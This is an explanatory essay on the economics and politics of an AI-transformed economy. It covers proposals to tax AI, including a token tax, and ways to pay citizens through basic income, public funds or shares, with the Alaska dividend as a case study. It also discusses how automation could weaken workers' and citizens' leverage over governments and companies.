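Tabarrok argues that governments can find large sums, citing US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slaveowners after abolition, which was roughly 5%. The British case also shows the importance of political power, since the money went to slaveowners and none went to the people they had enslaved.

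The main reply to Tabarrok is that workers' influence may depend on their share of income, even if their welfare depends on how much they earn. In the extreme scenario for 2030, labour's earnings per dollar of capital income fall from $1.50 to about 82 cents. Workers can still buy as much as before, but owners of capital have far more to spend on lobbying, campaigns and media. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect owners who receive a much larger share of national income to gain political power too. Trammell and Patel (2025) go further and argue that once most people lose their economic power to AI, they will also lose their political power.

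Political influence may not follow earnings from work so closely. Retired people earn little from work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Many workers also own shares through pension funds, so workers and owners of capital are not separate groups. But Tabarrok's calculation assumes the state is willing to make up any shortfall, and that willingness could weaken as labour's share of income falls.

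### What else a state could tax

Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on consumption should become the main source of revenue while people still do most of the consuming. A constant 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Owners of capital pay it when they spend, and it does not penalise saving, since the rate is the same whether they spend now or later. Replacing all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%. At such rates, evasion would grow and people would do more for themselves at home to avoid the tax.

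A consumption tax collects little from owners who reinvest almost everything. A corporate profit tax reaches that income earlier, though it currently takes less than wage taxes do. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the US government would collect about 15% of AI gains that went only to capital owners in the top fifth of households, compared with 25.9% if those households received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income. In their most disruptive scenario, AI lowers federal debt after 30 years by 49% of GDP in the first case and 94% in the second.

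So debt falls relative to its projected path even when capital takes all the gains, and a smaller labour share need not bankrupt the state. However, much of the improvement comes from assuming that public spending will grow more slowly than the economy. In the mildest of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, this assumption accounts for 30 of the 39 percentage points by which debt falls. US politicians have generally let most spending outside the largest benefit programmes keep pace with GDP.

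Profit taxes work best on rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to invest. A company with a near-monopoly on a powerful AI model would still run it even if the state took much of the excess profit. But tax officials find it hard to tell rents from a fair reward for risk, and multinationals can book their profits in low-tax countries.

Taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages investment, and capital can move abroad. Korinek and Lockwood therefore give capital taxes a supporting role at first. These taxes become the main tool later, when AI systems own most capital and reinvest the proceeds for their own purposes, so that little reaches human consumers. Taxing more now then leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the AI's capital a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. The model assumes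 that a human government can still tax an entity that owns everything, which may be the hardest part to achieve.

Robot taxes and taxes on computing power fall on particular kinds of capital. Supporters of robot taxes argue that governments tax wages more heavily than machines, which gives firms a reason to replace a worker even when the machine is no better. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a robot tax could encourage inventors to build tools that help workers, as long as labour still has value. To raise revenue, however, they prefer to tax the services that robots and computers provide to consumers, because taxing the equipment would discourage useful investment.

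### How a token tax would work

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually bill business customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out how to collect the tax.

With a 10% tax, an AI company that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. The cloud company whose computers run the model keeps a record of the tokens, works out the tax and reports it to the government. It checks the count in up to three stages:

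1. It compares the AI company's figures with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from Norway, which uses standard rates to limit tax avoidance.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model produces its output.

Irwin, Wu and Barez say nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways, a company can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and many models produce reasoning that the auditor never sees. For now the tax would need the third stage, which companies are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets. A company that sells its own models from its own data centres would also be checking itself.

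Some of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, inspectors can check invoices and bank records, as they do for other sales taxes. The number of tokens matters more when a company gives AI away or bundles it with something else, because then there is no separate bill to tax.

A larger difficulty is that the tax would exempt AI services sold from one business to another, because Irwin, Wu and Barez follow Korinek and Lockwood in taxing only final consumption. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it also lets a firm replace its whole accounts department with AI and pay no token tax. The tax would therefore do little to remove the incentive to replace workers, even though removing it is one of the reasons Irwin, Wu and Barez give for the tax. The state could still collect revenue from the firm through a general consumption tax on its sales.

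They also worry that companies could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own machines, which leaves no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep records. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware that can report how it is used. Both could take years to build. Much of the use these measures would uncover is internal to businesses and would be exempt, so the case for building them is stronger if governments tax business use.

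Relocation is less of a problem for this tax than for a profit tax. The tax is due where the customer is, so an AI company gains nothing by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries with no AI companies of their own still receive revenue. A company could still move its headquarters, and Irwin, Wu and Barez accept that high taxes drive innovative firms away. They would therefore exempt small firms and phase the tax in only once AI profits become very large. They give a similar answer to the objection that the tax would stop cheap AI from spreading through the economy.

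Another objection is that the United States or China could block the tax. The United States has already threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that a group of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed the GDPR and the AI Act despite American opposition. The AI Act's postponement weakens that precedent. Irwin, Wu and Barez also concede that the tax would be expensive to administer, but expect the cost to be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose.

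### What happens as AI gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Suppose an employee earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, and an AI now does the same job for $5,000 a year. Even if the token tax covered business use, a 10% rate would raise only $500. If the price falls 13-fold over the next year, the same work will cost about $385 and yield about $38 in tax. If prices keep falling at that rate, purchases of that work will have to grow 13-fold every year to keep revenue at $500.

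Use does not seem to be growing that quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This measures hardware capacity rather than purchases, but it is well short of 13-fold.

Total spending on AI is still rising because customers keep moving to newer and more demanding models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen despite falling prices, because the models had grown larger. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A token tax could therefore raise more money each year for some time. But its revenue would depend on how much people spend on AI, which could be a small and shrinking fraction of the wages AI replaces.

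A fixed charge per token would not shrink with the price, but it would soon become prohibitive. If the price of a token fell 13-fold in a year, a charge that began at 10% of the price would end the year at 130%. Irwin, Wu and Barez seem to overlook the difference between a fixed charge and a percentage when they compare their token tax with a tax on computing power. They propose a percentage of the bill, so the tax falls whenever a company passes on its savings. Yet they argue that if a company halves the computation behind 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation halves while the token tax stays the same, as a fixed charge would.

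Taxes on consumption and profit hold up better when prices fall. If a firm keeps the money it saves by using AI, its profits rise and the state can tax them. If it cuts its prices instead, its customers have more to spend on other things, and the state can tax that spending. A token tax might usefully supplement these taxes, but it could not replace today's taxes on wages.

### The case for acting early

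Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass token taxes before those governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They compare a government without that incentive to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other income not earned by its citizens' work and so depends little on taxing them. They overstate the comparison by falsely claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

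If wages no longer funded the state, governments would lose a reason to spend money on citizens but would still have every reason to collect revenue. A token tax passed today could secure that revenue without settling who benefits from it, and a government that lived on token taxes could itself resemble a rentier state. Passing the tax early protects citizens more if the same law also commits the government to paying the money out.

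Waiting to tax AI might do little economic harm. Dynan and colleagues note that a consumption tax introduced after AI has made its owners rich would still apply to most of their gains, if they had not yet spent them. The stronger reasons to act early are that owners will have more money to fight a tax later and that governments need years to broaden consumption taxes, reduce evasion and learn to identify excess profits. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting this work now.

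Acting early also means acting before anyone knows which scenario will come true, and a heavy tax on AI would be a mistake if AI's effects turned out to be modest. Parliaments could instead pass a law now that raises the rate automatically if, say, the labour share falls below 50%. This would fit Irwin, Wu and Barez's proposal to wait for very large profits before phasing the tax in. Some of the companies that would pay the tax accept the general idea. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, calls for new sources of tax revenue if AI causes unprecedented unemployment.

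Such support is easy to give while the tax is hypothetical, and AI companies would have years to lobby for repeal before the higher rate took effect. A tax that starts at 1% might be harder to repeal than one that starts at zero, because officials would already be collecting it and a public programme would depend on the money.

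## Paying people an income or giving them ownership

A government that raises money from AI can pay it out as an income or use it to make people owners of part of the economy. Both could pay a person the same amount every month, but they would leave people in different positions if somebody in power wanted to stop the payments.

### Who controls the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, arranges the main proposals by how much control citizens would get over the machines and companies that produce the income. The essay's definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, includes robots that can do physical work.

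Philanthropy gives citizens the least control, because the owners of the machines would decide whether to share. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Universal basic income, a cash payment from the government to everyone, ranks next. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more control, because the state owns shares and can pay out the returns. If those returns come from AI, the result is an AI dividend, a regular equal payment to everyone. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold shares in their own names.

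Guaranteed access to computing power is not on this scale. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get a portion of a powerful AI to use, sell or donate. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, attributes the idea to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

| | Who holds the asset | Who votes it | Who can stop the payment | What a citizen can do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners | Private owners | The legislature, or a government that withholds the money | Vote, protest, or sue if the law still promises payment |
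| AI dividend from a public fund | The state | Officials or the fund's board | Whoever controls the fund or the budget | The same, but a later government could resume payment from the fund |
| Individually owned shares | Each citizen | Each citizen, unless the shares carry no votes or a manager casts them | The company's board, or a state that taxes or seizes the shares | Vote against the directors, sue, or sell if the rules allow |
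| Guaranteed computing power | Usually an AI or cloud company | The company's shareholders | The company, or the state that pays it | Complain or sue, with no asset to fall back on |

A public fund has an advantage over a tax office because it still owns a company's shares and receives its dividends if the company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho add that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more control over companies than millions of small shareholdings would. But this works only if citizens control the government. If the government has stopped answering to them, a fund with votes in every large AI company makes the government more powerful.

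People could use computing power directly, for example to run an AI that reads contracts or argues with officials for them. But a company can cut off access in seconds, and a fixed amount of computing power would quickly lose its resale value. If the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, an amount worth $1,000 today would sell for about $77 next year. A fixed share of all computing power would hold its value better.

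To illustrate the far end of their scale of control over capital, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some equipment with a "kill switch", so that its owner could redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then switch off capital much as strikers withdraw their labour. They acknowledge that the idea might sound cartoonish and that, done badly, it would carry immense risks.

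### Why a state might give shares instead of cash

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons for the state to give people shares, even though those who want the security of ownership could buy shares with a basic income. People used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund can also invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers, and can vote all its shares together.

Their other reason is that one person's choice to sell affects everybody else. Someone who sells a few voting shares gives up very little power, but if millions do the same, whoever buys the shares may end up controlling the economy.

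From late 1992 the Russian government gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which the holder could exchange for shares or sell. Inflation was severe and many families needed money, so many sold their vouchers cheaply. Others put them into investment funds that later collapsed. Company managers and a small number of investors gained control of much of Russian industry.

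A ban on selling would prevent this, and the United States has tried one. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating corporations that received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Alaska Natives became the shareholders, who elect the directors and receive any dividends but generally cannot sell their shares unless shareholders vote to allow it. The restriction was due to end in 1991, but Congress extended it. Because of the restriction, shareholders keep their votes but can't sell their stake if the company is badly run.

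Ownership might also change how companies behave. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate too much because each company's layoffs reduce demand for all of them, and it bears only part of that loss. In this model, basic income leaves the incentive to automate too much unchanged, giving workers equity reduces it, and only a tax on automation removes it. The result depends on how much layoffs reduce demand. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

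### How the criteria conflict

A policy that gives people power may still be a poor way to support someone who has just lost a job. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven economic policies on four criteria:

- **Agency:** whether the policy gives people power, including democratic power.
- **Welfare:** whether it supports living standards and resilience.
- **Durability:** whether it holds up across different economic scenarios.
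- **Feasibility:** whether governments could introduce and run it.

The essay appeared in July 2026 from the DeepMind Institute, which publishes its pieces as the views of their authors and not of Google.

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of AI agents to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends phasing policies in, with a negative income tax as the main policy and targeted industrial policy to support it. A negative income tax pays people more the less they earn. Suppose someone with no earnings gets $12,000 a year, and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 then gets a payment of $7,000, and the payment reaches zero at $24,000 of earnings.

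Under a guaranteed income, payments rise automatically as wages fall, so the same law works whether AI displaces a few workers or most of them. Tax offices already collect most of the information they would need to run it. But recipients gain no ownership, and a legislature can lower the guarantee at any time. The policy does well on welfare, durability and feasibility but badly on agency.

Individually owned shares have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. To pay every American adult $12,000 a year from shares that yield 4%, the state would have to give each of them $300,000 worth. For about 267 million adults, that comes to $80 trillion, more than two-fifths of everything American households owned in 2025. A smaller grant would be easier to fund but would not replace a wage. A government might therefore start with cash and build up ownership over the years, which a slower transition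 would give it more time to do.

A payment can be durable in this sense, suiting every economic scenario, and still end because politicians need the money for something else.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a universal dividend, in equal amounts, every year since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution created the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral revenue. The state has to keep the principal invested and cannot spend it. The legislature added the dividend by ordinary law in 1980.

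The law sets out a formula:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the past five years.
2. Take 21% of the total.
3. Set aside half of that for dividends.
4. Divide it among the eligible residents.

If the fund earned $13 billion over five years, for example, $1.365 billion would go to dividends, or $2,100 for each of 650,000 residents. Using five years of income smooths out good and bad years in the markets.

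For a long time the formula operated automatically and the public defended it. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. This is good evidence that a universal payment can build public support for itself.

Then oil prices fell. By 2016 Alaska had a multibillion-dollar deficit, and lawmakers could not agree on how to close it. The formula called for nearly $1.4 billion in dividends that year (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*), but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,000 (The Nome Nugget, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*). Walker said he had not enjoyed the veto but felt he had no choice (Anchorage Daily News, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*).

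State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends without approving the money each year, which would have left the governor nothing to veto. A lower court upheld the veto on the narrow ground that a governor could block the transfer into the account that pays dividends.

Alaska's supreme court went further in August 2017, ruling in *Wielechowski v. State* (Winfree, 2017) that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the fund's income from the constitution's general ban on setting revenue aside for a particular purpose. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as iNFOnews quoted the ruling.

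Wielechowski warned that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that requires the payment (Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). The formula remained in law, but in every year through 2025 the state paid less than it requires. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised to pay the full dividend and make up for the earlier cuts, but the legislature did not fund his promise. The dividend lost much of its value even though Alaskans still had jobs, competitive elections and independent courts, and had not suffered the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

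Citizens still got some benefit from the money cut from their dividends. The sum that Walker vetoed stayed in the fund, and since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both public services and dividends. Some residents may well have preferred a smaller cheque to a closed school. The constitution protected the fund's principal, so politicians used the income instead, and the fund has survived with more than $80 billion.

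### What the law protects

Federal law also treats a promised payment differently from property. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security, the US public pension system, for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party, and stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed after he joined the system. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions gave him no property right to the benefits and that Congress could change those benefits.

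If Nestor had owned shares, the Fifth Amendment would have forbidden the government from taking them for public use without just compensation. It would not protect citizens' interest in a public fund, because the fund's shares would belong to the government. Only shares held in people's own names, or in a trust for named people, would clearly qualify as private property.

Even then the protection has limits. Congress can tax dividends heavily without paying compensation. In 1933 the US government made people hand over most of their gold at the official price of $20.67 an ounce, and the next year it raised the price to $35. The owners it had compensated missed a 69% gain.

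Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect a state to abandon people who don't work. Rich countries already support pensioners, disabled people and the destitute, and wealthy taxpayers fund the courts and tax inspectors that make other wealthy people pay. This is a serious reason not to assume that a basic income must collapse. But most pensioners once worked, and most workers expect to grow old, so voters have a personal interest in pensions. The owners of an automated economy would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income one day.

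### The English aristocracy and the limits of ownership

Even if the law protects people's property, they may lose power as other things become more important than what they own. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) disputes the idea that in a gradual transition humanity could stay in charge as a class of rentiers, living well off the capital it owns while contributing little. Millidge still accepts that this could happen, and says it may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view.

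Millidge compares human owners with England's landed aristocracy, whose history Duvenaud reads as a warning. Aristocrats did not necessarily know which railway or cotton mill to back, and the people who built and ran the new industries overtook them. People who own shares in AI-run companies would be in an even weaker position, because they would need AIs to explain what the companies were doing and whether the managers were cheating them.

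Landowners who had coal under their fields or owned streets in central London grew very rich, while those who depended on farm rents suffered from the late 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed prices down. Many families stayed wealthy long after they had lost political control, and the whole process took more than a century. An AI economy that doubled every few years could leave its owners much less time to adapt.

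*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour will make factories, data centres and other non-human resources more important and entrench whoever is already powerful. Ordinary shareholders could still lose control of their capital. Whether or not that happens, people who have only their labour to offer do badly.

Diversification would have helped the aristocrats, because an estate with shares in every company would have profited from the railways and mills without having to pick the winners. A modern index fund diversifies automatically, but it usually buys a company's shares only after they list on a stock exchange, when founders and early investors may already have taken much of the gain.

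A diversified fund's share of all capital also shrinks if citizens live on its payouts. Suppose a citizens' fund starts with 10% of all capital, and all capital earns 15% a year. The fund pays out 5% of its value each year and grows by 10%, while the other owners reinvest everything and grow by 15%. After 20 years, the fund and its annual payments are 6.7 times as large, but its share of all capital has fallen to about 4.4%. To keep their share, citizens would have to reinvest all of the fund's returns, so it could pay them nothing.

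Voting rights could give citizens influence as well as money, since shareholders can remove directors. But some founders hold special shares with extra votes. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has controlled about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Trammell and Ho suggest that new ownership structures could instead let minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. Citizens would still have to understand those changes to use the veto well.

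Constitutional protection is the hardest safeguard to defend, because the aristocrats had a lot of it and still lost power. They could block any law in the House of Lords until 1911, when they gave up that veto because the government threatened to have the king appoint hundreds of new members. A constitutional right to Alaska's oil-funded dividend might have stopped Walker's veto in 2016, but a similar right to an AI dividend would be less reliable if the government no longer needed its citizens' consent to change the constitution. So although diversification answers much of Millidge's argument about wealth, votes and constitutions answer less of his argument about power.

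### Proposals in the United States

The most ambitious American proposal is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would end up with half of each company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to separate their other lines of business so that the tax fell only on AI. The president would appoint a seven-member board, subject to Senate approval, to vote the shares.

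Sanders wants the board to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. With half the votes, the fund could stop a resolution but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. This could give the public a real say over AI, but it would also give one president's appointees a lot of power over the industry.

The payments look less secure than the shares. McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) puts the fund's estimated value at about $7 trillion. The bill would authorise Congress to appropriate 5% of the shares' average market value each year. That is about $350 billion, enough for the initial $1,000 per person that Sanders estimates. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies make no profit. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their market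 value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or roughly $200 per person. The board could press for larger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to spend on new models and data centres.

Because the bill relies on annual appropriations, a future Congress could shrink the dividend without repealing the law or selling any shares, much as Alaska's legislature has done. Some of the money would go to housing, education and health care, so the dividend would compete with other public spending from the start.

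A court could block the transfer before anyone received a payment. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or their shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The same property rights that would protect citizens' shares from a later government also protect current shareholders. A government could avoid this problem by buying shares at the market price, but it would need far more money.

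Donald Trump has also discussed public stakes in AI companies, saying in June that the American public could become "a partner". As of July, the research service found that nobody had released details of his talks with the companies. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and has named universal capital accounts as another option. Anthropic's US policy framework has several tiers, and only the highest covers the case where work no longer provides most people's income.

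Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also welcome the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that pays its citizens from AI profits would lose money by restricting AI. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund for bailouts, but it could not remove that conflict of interest. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, counter that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

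Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and in late August the research service was still analysing it as a proposal. Unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

Congress has already passed a much smaller form of universal capital. A July 2025 law created "Trump accounts", which give $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028 and invest it in a fund of mostly American shares. The child owns the account, so a later Congress would find it harder to take the money than to cancel a promised payment. But the fund's manager votes the shares, and at 7% a year the $1,000 would grow to only about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

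## Keeping the power to withhold work, taxes and obedience

When Alaska's politicians cut the dividend, residents could vote against them but had little else to threaten them with. They could not withhold state income tax, for example, because Alaska had abolished it in 1980, when oil money made it unnecessary. Bargaining leverage is what people can credibly withhold from those in power, such as labour, taxes or obedience. When people have no leverage, a government can repeal a law or cut a payment at little risk to itself.

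### When a threat works

A threat works if carrying it out would hurt those in power more than giving in. Suppose a company makes $1 million a day and its workers have enough savings to strike for 30 days. The strike would cost the company $30 million, so it is better off agreeing to a pay rise worth $20 million. If AI can keep 70% of the business running, the same strike would cost only $9 million, and the company is better off refusing.

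The company also has to believe that the workers would go through with it. If *p* is the probability that people carry out a threat, *C* is what it would cost those in power and *D* is the cost of giving in, conceding makes sense when

*p* × *C* > *D*.

AI can reduce *C* by doing the work of people who stop working. It can reduce *p* by helping the authorities find organisers and break up a protest before it grows.

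Workers' leverage may not fall steadily as automation proceeds. If AI can do 70% of a business's work but the business cannot run without the other 30%, the remaining workers can still shut it down. There are also fewer of them, so the company can afford to offer each one more. They lose this leverage once AI can do the last essential task.

### Strikes, taxes, orders and land

In August 1981, nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. They had rare skills and seemed able to ground the country's airlines. But supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept more than half of flights running, and President Reagan fired over 11,000 strikers. AI could give any employer a similar reserve workforce.

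In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect most large firms to start by hiring fewer junior staff and only later to dismiss people, working up through the ranks. A hiring freeze gives existing staff little reason to strike, and people the firm never hired cannot strike.

Governments depend on taxpayers in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues note that tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay or fell behind on the poll tax, a new flat-rate local tax, and the government announced its abolition the next year. If a handful of AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, a refusal by ordinary households would cost the treasury little. The companies would gain leverage instead, because the government would lose a lot of revenue if one of them moved abroad.

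Those in power also need people to carry out their orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) counts refusals, resignations and whistleblowing among society's "implicit guardrails". One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of an American attack was a false alarm and reported it as one. Fisher slightly misdescribes this as a refusal to launch nuclear weapons, but is right on the main point, that Petrov used his own judgement instead of trusting the computer.

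Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. With AI workers, a small group could do as much without persuading anyone else that it was right. A leader would not need to automate the whole army to seize power, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest did not intervene.

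Weapons have changed this kind of leverage before. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small, chariot-riding elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. Automated weapons could reverse this, because whoever controls them needs factories and chips more than willing soldiers.

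Finally, communities can refuse to give a project land, electricity or water. Better AI does not make their consent unnecessary in the same way, because a data centre still needs a site and electricity. But it does make each site more valuable, which gives a company more reason to pay residents, look elsewhere, or persuade a higher level of government to overrule them.

### The intelligence curse

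Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of whoever is in charge. If AI takes away both reasons, those in power lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

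They use it to answer the common reply that some jobs will last because people prefer humans to do them. Even if parents always prefer human teachers, nobody will pay those teachers if the government has lost its reason to fund schools and the parents have lost their wages. Companies would also have less reason to treat workers well. Technology firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because they were competing to hire them, and a firm that no longer needs programmers can stop offering these benefits.

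Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even a negligent ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work. They note that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while reducing its dependence on oil. AI doesn't run out and keeps improving, and it can replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to pay.

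Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If governments came to rely on corporate taxes as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But a successful tax on AI profits would produce the same shift, so the figure can't show whether a government is abandoning its citizens or raising money to support them.

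Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run. Much of their case rests on the example of oil states, and the evidence on those states is more divided than they suggest.

### Evidence from oil states

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and other factors. He found evidence for several explanations, including that oil money let governments tax lightly and spend generously, which weakened demands for a say in government, and that it let them spend more on repression.

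Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought comparisons between countries could be misleading, because a country like Saudi Arabia might have been authoritarian even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals.

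Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that such a long period hid an important change. Until the 1970s foreign companies took much of the profit from oil, and then many governments nationalised the industry. From about 1980, Andersen and Ross found, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the political effect depends on who receives the money. A country could have an enormous AI industry without becoming a rentier state if the profits stayed in private hands, though its people might then have little leverage over the companies.

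Oil also seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to bring democracies down. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy for more than six decades when it found oil in 1969, with capable officials, working courts and a press that scrutinized them. By 2025 its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. This supports the gradualist hope that institutions built in advance can manage a windfall well.

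However, the Norwegian state continued to depend on its people's work and taxes after the oil money started coming in. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, much of the rest comes from taxing residents' wages and spending, and most adults work. Norwegians therefore kept their leverage, so we cannot learn from their experience how a democracy would treat people who had lost that leverage.

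Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more useful comparison for that purpose, because neither ruler had to win a free election. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

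Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Omanis therefore seem to have gained from the threat of rebellion, even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI. A ruler who makes concessions under pressure can withdraw them when the pressure passes, and AI surveillance and cheap drones would make another revolt easier to prevent.

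### Two experiments on taxation

Two field experiments tested whether paying tax itself makes people demand more from a government, which comparing countries cannot show. The experiments assigned people or neighbourhoods at random.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A lottery decided which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods tax collectors would visit. For most residents, the campaign was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, measured by whether people attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government, rose by about five percentage points, or 31%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, so the increase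 was more than a change in survey answers.

Far fewer than half of the owners paid, even in the taxed neighbourhoods. Being asked for money may have been enough to make some people want a say in how the government spent it.

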